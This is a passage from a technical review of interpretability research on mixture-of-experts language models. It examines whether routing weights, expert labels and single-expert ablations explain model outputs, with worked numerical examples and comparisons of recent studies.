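The layer keeps the k experts with the highest values and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its routing weight gᵢ:

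y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts

The other experts do not run. Some models apply the softmax only to the chosen experts' scores, so the weights in the sum add up to 1. The model then adds y to the token's hidden state and passes the result on.

Suppose a layer has four experts, A to D, with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and runs the two with the highest scores. Softmax converts these scores to weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so A and B run. A outputs the vector (0.3, 0.4), with length 0.5, and B outputs (4, 0), with length 4. After weighting, A contributes (0.19, 0.26) and B contributes (0.95, 0). A log that ranked experts by routing weight would put A first, since its weight is nearly three times B's, even though B's contribution is nearly three times as long.

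*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) measures an expert's activity as its routing weight times the length of its output vector, because an expert with a high weight may still output almost nothing and so barely change the hidden state.

Other researchers put more trust in the weights. Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2025), in *MoE Lens*, report that the output of the highest-weighted expert in DeepSeekMoE closely approximates the combined output of all six chosen experts. Their cosine similarity was as high as 0.95 in some layers, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. But the researchers added the token's existing hidden state to both vectors before comparing them, so the two would look alike even if the experts had contributed little.

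A log of the chosen experts can hold a lot of information. OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, chooses 8 of 64 experts in each of its 16 layers. That allows 64!/(8! × 56!) sets per layer, or about 4.4 billion, so the entropy of one layer's entry could reach 32 bits, compared with 2 for the robot's four modules. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which chooses 4 of 32, allows about 36,000 sets per layer, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which chooses 8 of 128, allows 1.4 trillion. Actual entropy is lower because routers use some sets more than others. Still, *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) cites security research showing that a record of the chosen experts can leak information about what a user asked. The logs do contain information about the text, but a person cannot extract it by reading a list of expert numbers.

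### Keeping every expert busy

Without a correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, and the rest hardly learn. Developers prevent this with load balancing. A common method adds a penalty to the training objective:

L = E Σ fᵢPᵢ

Here E is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that expert i receives, and Pᵢ is that expert's average softmax value. With four experts and one choice per token, even use gives 4 × 4 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 1. Sending every token to the same expert with a softmax value of 1 gives 4.

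The penalty does not depend on what the text is about, so it can discourage experts from specialising neatly by subject. If a model balances its experts' load over a single medical article, training pushes it to spread the article's tokens across all of them, including any that would otherwise have specialised in something else.

Falke and colleagues measured this conflict with Wikipedia articles in eight languages, most of them in different scripts. Their small model chose 4 of 32 experts, so each language could have had four of its own. To measure specialisation, they calculated the share of each expert's tokens that came from its most common language, then averaged the shares. When they balanced expert use over one sequence of text at a time, more even use meant less specialisation. Balancing over more sequences, up to 64, allowed both more even use and more specialisation. They found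 the same pattern in a model 35 times larger.

They also built a router that reserved four experts for each language. The model predicted text poorly when the router sorted every token by language. It did best when the router sorted only the half or so that a classifier could most confidently assign to a language, and let the rest, such as digits and punctuation, go to any expert. This version beat every learned router in the comparison. Experts for whole domains can therefore be useful, at least when the domains are as distinct as Thai and Hebrew, but even then routing by domain worked well for only about half the tokens.

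### Looking for a medical expert

Researchers usually identify a domain's experts by counting the tokens sent to each expert. Chaudhari and colleagues define an expert's specialisation in a domain as the share of the domain's tokens for which the router chooses it. In DeepSeekMoE, which chooses 6 of 64 routed experts for each token, an expert with no speciality would receive about 9.4% of the tokens. Only a few experts in any domain received a much larger share.

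In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues took the share of medical, mathematical or foreign-language text routed to each expert and subtracted the share of general text routed to it. Most differences were close to zero, but a few were large. Routing depended most on language in the first and last layers, while the middle layers tended to send different languages to similar experts. When the researchers steered the router towards middle-layer experts that were active on English maths or medicine, the models improved by 1% to 2% on the same subjects in other languages, so the comparison had evidently identified useful experts.

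"Medical expert" can be a misleading label even for an expert that the router favours for medical text. Suppose the router chooses an expert for 30% of medical tokens and 9% of all others, and 2% of the text is medical. Out of 10,000 tokens, the expert receives 60 medical ones and 882 others. It looks strongly medical by the usual count, yet about 94% of the tokens it receives are not medical. Someone who read "medical expert active" in a log of ordinary text would usually be misled.

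Lasy and colleagues make the same objection to labelling experts by language. An expert that often processes Spanish may also process many other kinds of text, and Spanish may be only a small part of the total.

They also tested for domain experts by checking where each expert's tokens came from. They ran about 10 million tokens through gpt-oss-20b from 16 parts of the Pile, a large text collection, including code from GitHub, scientific papers and medical abstracts. For every expert and every part, they divided the part's share of the expert's tokens by its share of the whole collection. If experts specialised in these domains, most ratios would be near 0 and a few would be very high. Some experts did have a high ratio for code or for papers, but most ratios were close to 1.

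This agrees with a 2024 finding by the developers of Mixtral, an earlier mixture-of-experts model, who saw no obvious link between the topic of a text and the experts that handled it. The test would miss domains that span several of the Pile's sources, such as legal language that appears in both court rulings and news reports. But GitHub is a fair stand-in for code, and most experts received code about as often as it appeared in the collection.

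### The same few experts for every subject

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, a paper for the language-processing conference ACL 2026, Wang, Xu and colleagues make a stronger claim against the idea that experts specialise by subject. They argue that the same small group of experts, a "Standing Committee", dominates whatever the subject.

They used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and grouped the subjects into nine domains such as physics and business and law. They ran the questions through OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite and recorded the softmax values of all the experts at the last token of each input. For each domain, they listed the k experts with the highest average values. They compared the lists by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of experts that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. The average similarity was about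 0.87 in all three models. OLMoE's lists have eight experts, so two lists that share seven score 7/9, or 0.78, and two that share all eight score 1. Most pairs of domains in OLMoE must therefore have shared at least seven of their top eight experts.

To be considered for a layer's committee, an expert had to be on the list for more than 80% of the nine domains, meaning at least eight. From these candidates, the researchers selected those with the best combinations of high and stable rank. The committees they presented had two to five members. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 experts received 70.5% of the total weight. In one layer of OLMoE, two experts received 29.7%, compared with 3.1% under an even split.

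The result depends on reading the router at a single position. The last token of a multiple-choice prompt may be much the same in physics and law, and the model is certainly doing the same task at that point, which is giving an answer. Bandarkar and colleagues rejected this method for their own study because routing varies so much from token to token, partly with the part of speech. A committee at the last token is also compatible with balanced training, which evens out expert use across all tokens but allows a few experts to dominate at one kind of position. Wang, Xu and colleagues did, however, supplement their tests with general web text.

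Membership was also less stable than the name suggests. Reducing the number of experts chosen in OLMoE from eight to six left only 39% of the original members in the committee on average. Reducing it to four left 17%.

They also found that words such as "Which", "Suppose", "the" and "in" repeatedly went to the same committee members across domains, while chemical symbols and financial terms were spread over many experts. They conclude that the committee controls reasoning and grammar, and that the other experts handle specialised knowledge. Suppressing a committee badly damaged the model's answers, but they did not compare this with suppressing other experts. Knowing which words go to an expert also does not show what the expert does with them, so it would be safer to label an expert by the words it receives, such as "Suppose", than to call it a "reasoning controller".

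Even if the committee's role remains unclear, it limits what a reader can learn from a log. If the highest-weighted experts are much the same for a question about anatomy and one about contracts, their names will not help explain why the answers differ.

### What a linear router responds to

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick start from the equation z = Wx. Because the router only multiplies the hidden state by a fixed table, two tokens with similar hidden states must get similar scores. The difference between their scores is W(x₁ − x₂), and its length has a limit:

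‖Wx₁ − Wx₂‖ ≤ ‖W‖ ‖x₁ − x₂‖

Here ‖W‖ is the most that W can stretch any vector. This limit is loose because W may stretch most along a direction where real hidden states hardly vary. The paper derives a tighter limit by separating the main directions of variation in the data from the rest. In measurements on five models, tokens with similar hidden states got similar scores.

Very different hidden states can also get similar router scores. Suppose a router has two experts whose rows are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The hidden states (2, 1, 5) and (2, 1, −5) are far apart, but both get scores of 2 and 1 because each row has a zero in the third position. The paper's abstract calls similarity of hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar use of experts, but many pairs of very different tokens in its own measurements had similar scores, which shows that similarity is not necessary.

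The argument gives an exact answer to the first of the three questions, why this module was chosen. The router picked expert 17 because the token's hidden state scored higher on row 17 than on most other rows. Anyone with the model's weights can check this, but it leaves open why the hidden state had those values. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick conclude that understanding specialisation is at least as hard as understanding hidden states, which researchers have not managed even for ordinary models.

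The argument allows for experts that specialise by domain. If medical texts have similar hidden states, they will go to similar experts. The researchers found that general web pages and mathematical texts were separated in this way. They also found that context matters more in later layers. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" went to many of the same experts in an everyday sentence and in one about coding, but the overlap shrank in later layers.

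Their analysis of load balancing suggests why a text's subject may have so little effect on which experts are chosen. They treat each token's hidden state as the sum of a part m, shared by all tokens, and a part specific to that token. If Wm gives certain experts higher scores, it does so for every token, and the experts are used unevenly. The penalty therefore pushes the router towards a table W for which Wm adds the same amount to every expert's score, which changes neither the softmax nor the choice. If a training batch consists entirely of medical text, m includes whatever marks the text as medical, so the router learns to ignore it.

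The proof uses a simplified penalty and assumes small scores. The paper offers it as a possible explanation for an earlier finding that models balanced over small batches lose their specialisation by topic. It also fits the results of Falke and colleagues on balancing over more text. The router suppressed the shared part in later layers of gpt-oss-20b, while two models trained without the penalty showed no such pattern.

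The paper then reports three cases in which the choice of experts did not follow the content as one might expect. In one, three mixture-of-experts models processed solutions that 60 language models had written to 30 competition maths problems. Solutions to the same problem by different language models shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, about as many as solutions to different problems by the same language model. The choice of experts therefore depended as much on which model had written the solution as on which problem it solved.

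In another case, the model Ling-mini used nearly the same experts to read both requests in each pair. Once it began to write its answers, some pairs stayed similar and others diverged, and the prompts didn't indicate which would diverge. In a third, more extreme case, gpt-oss-20b used nearly the same experts in its later layers for a difficult exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon, until it began to answer the question. A log that covers only the prompt can therefore make two unrelated tasks look the same.

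### Bruises, resistors and computer code

Lasy and colleagues propose that each expert specialises in a set of largely unrelated subjects, which they call superposed specialisation. Text contains far more fine-grained subjects than a layer has experts, so each expert must cover several. Under domain specialisation, those subjects would be related, such as anatomy, diseases and surgery.

They give two reasons to expect the second arrangement. Subjects that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other, unlike anatomy and surgery, which often appear in the same paragraph. Load balancing also tends to spread the tokens of a medical article across different experts, particularly if the model balances over small batches.

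To test this, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into a small number of active features from a large list. Researchers label each feature by looking at the text that activates it most. For gpt-oss-20b, the list had 131,072 features, of which 64 or 128 were active for each token. For each expert, they selected the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They had a language model describe these features, then sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning.

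If an expert covered one coherent domain, all 20 of its features should fall into a single cluster. If its features were random and the 50 clusters were equal in size, they would occupy an average of 50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰), or about 16.6 clusters. The measured averages were 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE, each in the deepest layer tested. The experts' features were therefore more related than random ones, but they covered far more than a single theme.

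Expecting a domain to fall within one cluster is a harsh standard. With 50 clusters, anatomy and drug names might well fall into different ones, so a real medical expert could score 3 or 4, though it would be unlikely to score 11. Comparing the experts with the random figure also overstates their specialisation, because clusters of unequal size would lower that figure, bringing it closer to the observed averages.

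For example, the researchers picked expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b at random. The router chooses it for words about injuries, such as "bruised" and "blister", and about electronic components, such as diodes and resistors. It also handles the endings of brand names, along with punctuation and symbols in code, mathematics and legal citations. The log entry "expert 2 active" could refer to any of these uses, and a reader who had seen the expert chosen only in medical text would probably call it an injury expert.

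RouterInterp, the method the paper is named after, produces a longer label. For each of an expert's 45 most useful features, a language model reads passages where the feature is active, some in which the router chose the expert and some in which it did not. The language model then describes when the router chooses the expert. A second language model uses this description to judge whether the expert was active at the highlighted tokens in each of 100 new passages. The expert was active in 15 of them.

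On gpt-oss-20b, the descriptions had an average F1 score of 0.49. A table of the 100 tokens that most often went to each expert scored 0.30, and answering "yes" every time would score 0.26. On OLMoE, the descriptions scored 0.60 and the table scored 0.34.

The descriptions were clearly better than the alternatives, but still weak. In one version for gpt-oss-20b, precision was 0.47 and recall 0.64, so more than half of the "yes" answers were wrong and over a third of the active passages were missed. Some of the information in the features is lost when they are described in words. In one layer, a simple classifier that used the features directly predicted the router's choices with an F1 score of 0.73, although on a different test.

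### The case for narrow specialists

Herbst and colleagues reach a much more favourable conclusion. They describe experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a system for typesetting mathematics. They think earlier researchers missed this by looking for either broad subjects or particular words.

As part of their evidence, they trained simple classifiers to detect 58 concepts, such as verbs or LaTeX subscripts, from the activity of one to 64 neurons. In mixture-of-experts models, one neuron was often nearly enough, while ordinary models usually needed more. But they reported results for the best expert for each concept, and tested it only on tokens that the router had sent to it. The result shows how cleanly such a model can represent a concept, but doesn't establish how cleanly a typical expert does.

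To label whole experts, they ran 2 million tokens through three models in sequences of 32 tokens. For each expert, they kept the 40 sequences that contained its strongest contributions, measured as routing weight times output length. A language model wrote a label of 3 to 12 words from 20 of these sequences and a list of the next words that the expert's output made more likely. A second language model then used the label to distinguish 10 of the remaining sequences from 10 that belonged to other experts in the same layer. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8, and those for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model that uses the smallest share of its experts, often exceeded 0.9.

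Herbst and colleagues' best examples depend on looking at an expert's outputs as well as its inputs. The outputs of expert 59 in layer 14 of OLMoE favour words like "raid", "dungeon" and "damage", and the expert is most active in discussions of role-playing games. Its inputs alone would suggest a grammar expert, because they are mostly ordinary words such as "and", "of" and "into". The researchers compared its tokens with the layer's average, on a scale where 0 means the same mix and 1 means no overlap. At the finest level of detail, the expert scored 0.10 for the tokens it received and 0.42 for those it promoted.

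A high score does not guarantee a good label. Expert 60 in layer 9 has the label "Proper names and locations from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African", with a score of 0.88. After a closer study, Herbst and colleagues concluded that it detects fragments of spelling such as "iy" and "az", regardless of meaning. One of its strong examples was the website GuruFocus. The label fits most of the examples because such fragments are common in transliterated names. Similarly, an "obstacle avoidance" module that steers towards bright ground would pass most of its tests.

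The failures they report have a similar cause, which is that the label covers only part of what the expert does. One expert often completes "i.e.", which appeared in 11 of the 20 examples, so its label described abbreviations and left out its work on file paths, web addresses and the beginnings of words. Another expert promotes verbs in general, but its label described only verbs of "achievement and overcoming" and scored 0.18.

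### The trigger-and-target test

Herbst and colleagues also tested whether the labels predict what the experts do in new text. They picked 10 experts at random from each of three layers of OLMoE and had a language model write 20 test cases for each expert, using only its label. Each case has a trigger word, where the expert should be active, and a target word, which the expert should make more likely. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is "the" and the target is "room".

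They then ran the model and calculated how much each expert's output directly raised the score of the target word. In most cases, the expert with the matching label ranked first, or at least in the top eight of the 64. In 80% of the test cases written for other experts in the layer, the router did not choose that expert.

Ranking first is difficult, but ranking in the top eight is much easier. OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer for each token, and the other 56 contribute nothing, so any active expert that raises the target's score at all is automatically in the top eight. The baseline for the 80% figure is 87.5%, which is how often the router would pass over any given expert if it used them all equally. The evidence for the labels is the contrast between the two sets of cases, since the router consistently chose the experts on the cases written for them.

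The paper calls this "causal attribution", but the researchers changed nothing in the model and only divided up a word's score from a normal run. The calculation counts only an expert's direct effect on the output, not its effects through later layers, and relies on a linear approximation of the model's last processing step. It cannot show whether the model would have chosen another word without the expert, because other experts might have compensated. Of the three questions, the test gives evidence about what the module does, but not about whether choosing a different module would have changed the outcome.

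Herbst and colleagues warn against "overtrusting labels", since a short description can hide an expert's dependence on context or its interactions with other experts. They recommend treating labels as tentative summaries and checking them by ablation and on unfamiliar kinds of text.

### Why the scores disagree

Lasy and colleagues ran the labelling method of Herbst and colleagues in their own test. On OLMoE, which both teams studied, its labels scored 0.31, below the simple table of tokens. For 19% of the experts, they scored zero. The two tests differ in several ways:

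| | Herbst and colleagues | Lasy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the label should describe | What the expert does when it contributes most | When the router chooses the expert |
| Active passages in the test | From the expert's 40 strongest | Any with a token sent to the expert |
| Active and inactive passages | 10 and 10 | 15 and 85 |
| F1 for always answering "yes" | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| Their own labels on OLMoE | Mostly above 0.8 | 0.60 |

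The mix of active and inactive passages alone has a large effect on the score. Suppose a scorer using a label recognises 80% of active passages and mistakes 10% of inactive ones for active. With 10 passages of each kind, the scorer gives 8 correct "yes" answers and 1 wrong one, for an F1 score of 0.84. With 15 active and 85 inactive passages, it gives 12 correct and 8.5 wrong, and the F1 score falls to 0.68 although the label is no worse.

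That still leaves a large gap to 0.31. Lasy and colleagues also told their scorer not to count a matching word in the wrong context. The most important difference is probably where the active passages come from. An OLMoE expert receives an eighth of all tokens on average, or 250,000 out of 2 million. Herbst and colleagues wrote and tested each label on 40 sequences that contain the expert's most extreme outputs. If an expert has a dozen uses and one of them produces by far the largest outputs, a label for that use could score 0.9 on their test but fail on most ordinary text.

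The passages used to write the label seem to matter less. When Lasy and colleagues wrote labels for gpt-oss-20b from passages with high routing weights instead of large contributions, the labels scored 0.42 in their test, compared with 0.38 for the method of Herbst and colleagues. Nobody has varied the remaining differences one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Herbst and colleagues, because they wanted to describe what an expert adds and the rerun tested their labels against when the router picks it. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) is closer to their approach. It labels each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B by the features in the layer's output for which that expert is mainly responsible, on the grounds that the tokens an expert receives do not show what it adds. It too finds narrow specialities that people can understand. An expert could well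 receive unrelated tokens but make its largest contributions in one small area.

However, a log records every time the router chose an expert, and most of these cases are nothing like the expert's 40 strongest sequences. The scores from Lasy and colleagues are therefore the better guide to an ordinary log entry. A label from Herbst and colleagues would be more reliable if the log also recorded the size of each contribution and the reader ignored the small ones.

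A single expert may also be the wrong unit to study. Lasy and colleagues suggest studying the sets of experts that work on a token together, or the path that a token takes through the layers. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) instead uses a smaller unit, looking for domain specialisation in neurons, both within and across experts. If the neurons that deal with medicine are scattered over many experts, no expert's number can stand for medicine, even with a carefully worded label.

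Designers can also assign the roles in advance, but as with neural module networks, the experts may not specialise as intended. Some models that combine text with images or other data have one expert for information that the sources share and another for information found in only one of them. According to *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026), experts with different roles may still learn much the same thing, which makes explanations based on the roles less reliable.

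## Mixture-of-experts models: what happens when a chosen expert is removed

An accurate label for an expert doesn't show whether the expert affected an answer, because labels mostly come from watching a model run normally. To test this, researchers have to change the model. The simplest change is to delete one expert's contribution at one token and let everything else run.

### Deleting one expert at one token

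To ablate expert i at token t, researchers replace that expert's output with zero, run the remaining layers, and compare the model's loss with its loss in a normal run:

ΔLᵢ(t) = Lₜ(without i) − Lₜ

Here Lₜ = −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token in the text. Suppose this probability is 50% normally and 40% without the expert. The loss rises from 0.69 to 0.92, so the expert's importance at that token is about 0.22. A negative result means the model predicted the next token better without the expert.

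The measure captures only how much an expert helps the model predict the actual next token. If removing the expert makes the model replace one wrong guess with another, the loss may hardly change, even though the expert affected what the model would have written.

### Whether busy experts matter more

Developers who want a smaller model often rank its experts by a statistic from normal runs, such as how often the router chooses them, and delete the lowest-ranked ones. Anyone who treats the most frequent expert in a module log as the most important makes a similar assumption. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested whether such statistics predict the effect of removing an expert. In Pearl's terms, such a prediction moves from association to intervention.

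The study used four statistics, each averaged over a body of text: how often the router chose an expert, its average routing weight when chosen, the size of its activations, and how much those activations varied. It tested each statistic at five layers in each of three models (OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite), which makes 60 combinations. For each combination, it used 200 token positions from Wikipedia articles. At each position, it removed the active expert that scored highest on the statistic and, in a separate run, the one that scored lowest. If the statistic is a good guide, removing the highest-scoring expert should usually do more damage.

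Each result is a Cohen's d, the average difference in damage divided by the standard deviation of the differences. A value of 0 means that the statistic does not help predict the damage. None of the 60 values reached 0.23, and none passed both a significance test corrected for the number of comparisons and a second test less sensitive to extreme values.

As a control, Engmann and colleagues ranked the experts by their routing weight at each token instead of by an average. They accepted one signal from this test, in OLMoE's last layer (d = 0.231, 95% interval 0.09 to 0.37). The signal is weak, since the expert with the higher weight would matter more at about 59% of tokens if the differences were normally distributed.

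The difference between this control and the 60 failures is smaller than the paper suggests. In Qwen's last layer, variation in activations had a d of 0.222 and an interval from 0.08 to 0.36, nearly the same result as the control. Engmann and colleagues dismissed it because the second test gave p = 0.036, which was above the corrected threshold. But the routing weight in OLMoE also missed its corrected threshold, with p = 0.019 against a threshold of 0.01, so the same rule would exclude both results.

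They also describe the signs of the effects as inconsistent, as one would expect from chance. That is true of OLMoE, where 11 of the 20 values are positive. In the other two models, 33 of 40 are positive, including all 20 for the size and variation of activations. Because the tests overlap, this count is only weak evidence of a slight real signal. The intervals extend about 0.14 on either side of each estimate, too wide to rule out small effects, and Engmann and colleagues claim only that no statistic was reliably useful. Even if the signal is real, it would be too faint to help someone reading a log with a single token.

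The routing weight did predict how far removing an expert moved the hidden state, with a correlation between 0.56 and 0.74 across the 60 experts in each Qwen layer tested. But a larger change in the hidden state often makes little difference to the next token.

### Removing seven of the eight

Engmann and colleagues then removed several experts at once from a single layer of OLMoE, starting with the highest routing weight. The table gives the average increase in loss over 500 positions, with layers numbered from 0:

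| Experts removed (of 8) | Layer 0 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.060 | 0.155 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.073 | 0.290 |
| 7 | 0.028 | 0.083 | 0.431 |

An increase of 0.083 multiplies the probability of the next token by about 0.92, and an increase of 0.431 multiplies it by 0.65. Layers 1, 7 and 8 were as tolerant as the two earlier layers in the table. The model can lose so much of a layer because the token's hidden state also bypasses the experts, and the other 15 layers still run in full. Engmann and colleagues conclude that using these statistics to choose which experts to delete works in such layers because almost any choice would be harmless.

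The experts mattered much more for a minority of tokens than the averages suggest. With seven experts removed, the median increase in loss was below 0.02 in every layer tested, including the last. But for one token in twenty, the increase in the last layer was at least 2.63, which cuts the next token's probability to 7% of its former value or less. In layer 9 the corresponding figure was 0.71, enough to halve the probability. A user's complaint about one wrong word may well concern one of these tokens.

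All three models are highly redundant, running between 7% and 13% of their routed experts at each token. Engmann and colleagues leave open whether routing statistics would predict more in a model such as Mixtral, which runs two of only eight experts per layer. Their main test removed one expert at one position, whereas pruning in practice removes an expert everywhere and then retrains the model.

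### A case where one expert mattered

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) reports a much larger effect. Removing the expert with the highest weight in one layer of a small model cut the probability of "brain" as the next word after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6% to 3.9%. If "brain" had been the actual next word, the loss would have risen by log 4, or about 1.39, which is 17 times the average increase from removing the top expert in OLMoE's last layer.

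Their experts are far simpler than OLMoE's. Each one measures the hidden state h along a single direction d, puts the result through a fixed curve f, and writes along a single direction u:

E(h) = u × f(d · h)

Because u never changes, Ternovtsii and Bilak could work out which words each expert promotes. They call these experts "monosemantic by construction", meaning that each has one meaning, but after inspecting them, they judged only about 15% to be clear specialists.

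They also blocked the router from choosing particular experts. Blocking an expert associated with words about time cut the probability of such words by 34%, and blocking one associated with places cut the probability of place words by 23%. Blocking experts for numbers and for connecting words such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely chose them on the test prompts. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but this is a weak control. The model runs at most 12 of a layer's 1,024 experts for each token, so a random expert was almost certainly idle. Blocking a different active expert would have been a fairer comparison.

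A stronger test rewrote the output direction of the expert for places without changing the router. The probability of place words fell by 46% on prompts that called for them and did not change on control prompts.

The two papers differ in almost every respect that could affect the result:

| | Engmann and colleagues | Ternovtsii and Bilak |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Three, with 7 to 16 billion parameters | One design, with about 80 million |
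| Experts | Full sub-networks, 60 or 64 per layer | One input and one output direction, 1,024 per layer |
| Text | 200 sampled positions per test | Prompts, many chosen to suit the expert |
| Measure | Whether a statistic predicts the more damaging removal | Change in the probability of particular words |

The two studies' findings are compatible. Ternovtsii and Bilak found that removing one expert can matter a great deal, and they describe the shift on the medical prompt as the largest they saw from a single removal. Engmann and colleagues found that averages from normal runs do not predict which removals will matter. Their figures for the worst-affected tokens show that removing experts from OLMoE can matter too, at least in groups. It is unknown how often removing a single expert from a large model would matter as much as it did for "brain", and Ternovtsii and Bilak do not claim that their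 results extend to large models.

### When two experts each suffice

A removal that changes nothing is harder to interpret than one that changes a lot. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains the problem with a standard example of what philosophers call overdetermination. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither rock caused the bottle to break, because the other would have broken it anyway.

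The same thing can happen with two experts. Suppose a model has to choose between "brain" and everything else, and its other parts give "brain" a score of −2. Experts A and B each add 6. The probability of "brain" is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the total score:

| Experts running | Score | Probability of "brain" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 |
| Only one of them | 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 |
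| Neither | −2 | 11.9% | 2.13 |

Removing either expert alone raises the loss by 0.018, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would probably call both unimportant. Removing both raises it by 2.13. The single removals would also have shown almost no effect if neither expert had contributed anything, so a researcher can tell the two cases apart only by removing both experts together.

In this example, the researcher could also have looked at the score, which drops by 6 whenever one expert is removed. Mueller raises a related objection to his own argument. When several causes in a neural network push the same way, their effects often add up, so each has a measurable effect. He noted that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Researchers could still miss an effect if they measured only the probability, because a probability close to 100%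 may barely change when the score drops.

Mueller distinguishes this from preemption, in which a backup acts only if the first cause fails. Routers have a simple form of preemption built in. If researchers block an expert from selection, the router selects the next one in the ranking instead. Setting the expert's output to zero doesn't bring in a replacement, so the two tests can give different results for the same expert.

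Other parts of a model can also hide the effect of a removal without being backups. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied neurons in four language models that were judging whether statements were true. Some neurons act as counterweights, reducing the correct answer's lead in proportion to the signal from the main neurons that support it. Suppose a main neuron adds 3 to the lead and a counterweight subtracts 1. Deleting the main neuron removes both effects, so the lead falls by only 2 and the test understates the neuron's contribution by a third. Ahmad and colleagues found 52 counterweights among 81 neurons they had selected because their outputs favoured or suppressed words for truth or falsity. The models had no experts, so whether experts offset one another in this way remains to be tested.

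If removing a single expert causes no change on the chosen measure, this shows only that the rest of the model was enough without it at that token. The expert may still have contributed to the output, and may even have been enough by itself.

### Removing experts together

Removing several experts together can detect redundant causes, but the number of combinations grows quickly. For one token in one layer of OLMoE, the eight active experts can be removed in 255 combinations, which is manageable. Across all 16 layers, 128 experts are active, giving 8,128 pairs and more than 10³⁸ combinations in total. Engmann and colleagues tried only one order of removal. Mueller suggests searching step by step for sets that matter, and switching parts on where they are normally off.

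Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, compared replacing the router's first choice with replacing all its other choices together. In seven of nine tests across three models, replacing the first choice did more damage. The exceptions were two layers of OLMoE, including the last, where replacing the seven lower-ranked experts did more. In those layers, a log that recorded only the top expert would leave out the experts that together had the larger effect. In 24 of 39 cases, running one more of the chosen experts improved prediction. The gains were smaller for lower-ranked experts. In OLMoE's last layer, adding the second expert reduced the loss by 0.091, while adding the eighth reduced it by 0.003.

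Groups of experts can also matter for particular facts. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) looked for the experts behind a model's answer to a question by comparing languages in which it answered correctly with those in which it did not. Removing those experts disrupted the answer significantly more often than removing random ones, though far from always. Removing the experts found for a different question disrupted it only 2 or 3 percentage points more often than random removal, so the method had found experts specific to the question. The method worked less well when the model knew the answer in more than 80% of the languages, possibly because the model stores such facts more redundantly.

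Researchers can also remove parts of many experts at once. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* ranked the neurons in each layer by how much they contribute to text in a given domain, whichever expert they belong to. The top 6.25% of neurons overlapped by 58% to 74% between two samples of text from the same domain, and by 15% to 24% between samples from different domains. Removing a domain's top neurons showed that the model relies on them, although they were spread across experts that also serve other domains.

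A few experts are needed for nearly every task. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that deleting a handful of experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B or DeepSeek-R1 made the models produce repetitive text and lose reasoning ability. The same experts stood out whether the input was mathematics, code or Chinese exam questions. These experts are an exception to the general redundancy. But like the Standing Committee, they are used for every subject, so recording that they acted cannot explain why two answers differ.

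### Swapping experts

Removing an expert leaves a gap that the model would not normally have. To find out whether another choice would have changed the outcome, it is more direct to let other experts run instead. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, did this with correct solutions to maths problems that four models had written themselves. At each token they replaced the router's choice in the last layer with 32 other sets of the same size, drawn from its highest-scoring experts. They then measured the probability of the solution's next token. These are the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B:

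| Average probability with the other sets | Share of tokens | Probability with the router's set | Probability with the best set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 78.7% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 50% to 90% | 14.3% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
| 50% or less | 6.9% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

The choice of experts hardly mattered in the first row, but this is partly true by definition, since the row contains the tokens for which the other sets also did well. The row's share of all tokens, almost four-fifths, is more informative. In the last row the choice mattered a lot, and the gap between the router's set and the best one ranged from 11.8 to 24.9 percentage points across the four models.

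Yoon and colleagues call the router "uninformative" on these difficult tokens, which is a little harsh. They identified the best of 33 sets of experts with hindsight, and with that many sets, one will often come out well ahead by luck. The router's set ranked in the top ten on 36.7% of the difficult tokens, compared with 30.3% expected for a random set. Still, retraining only the last layer's router slightly improved two models' results on competition maths, so the router could learn to make some of the better choices.

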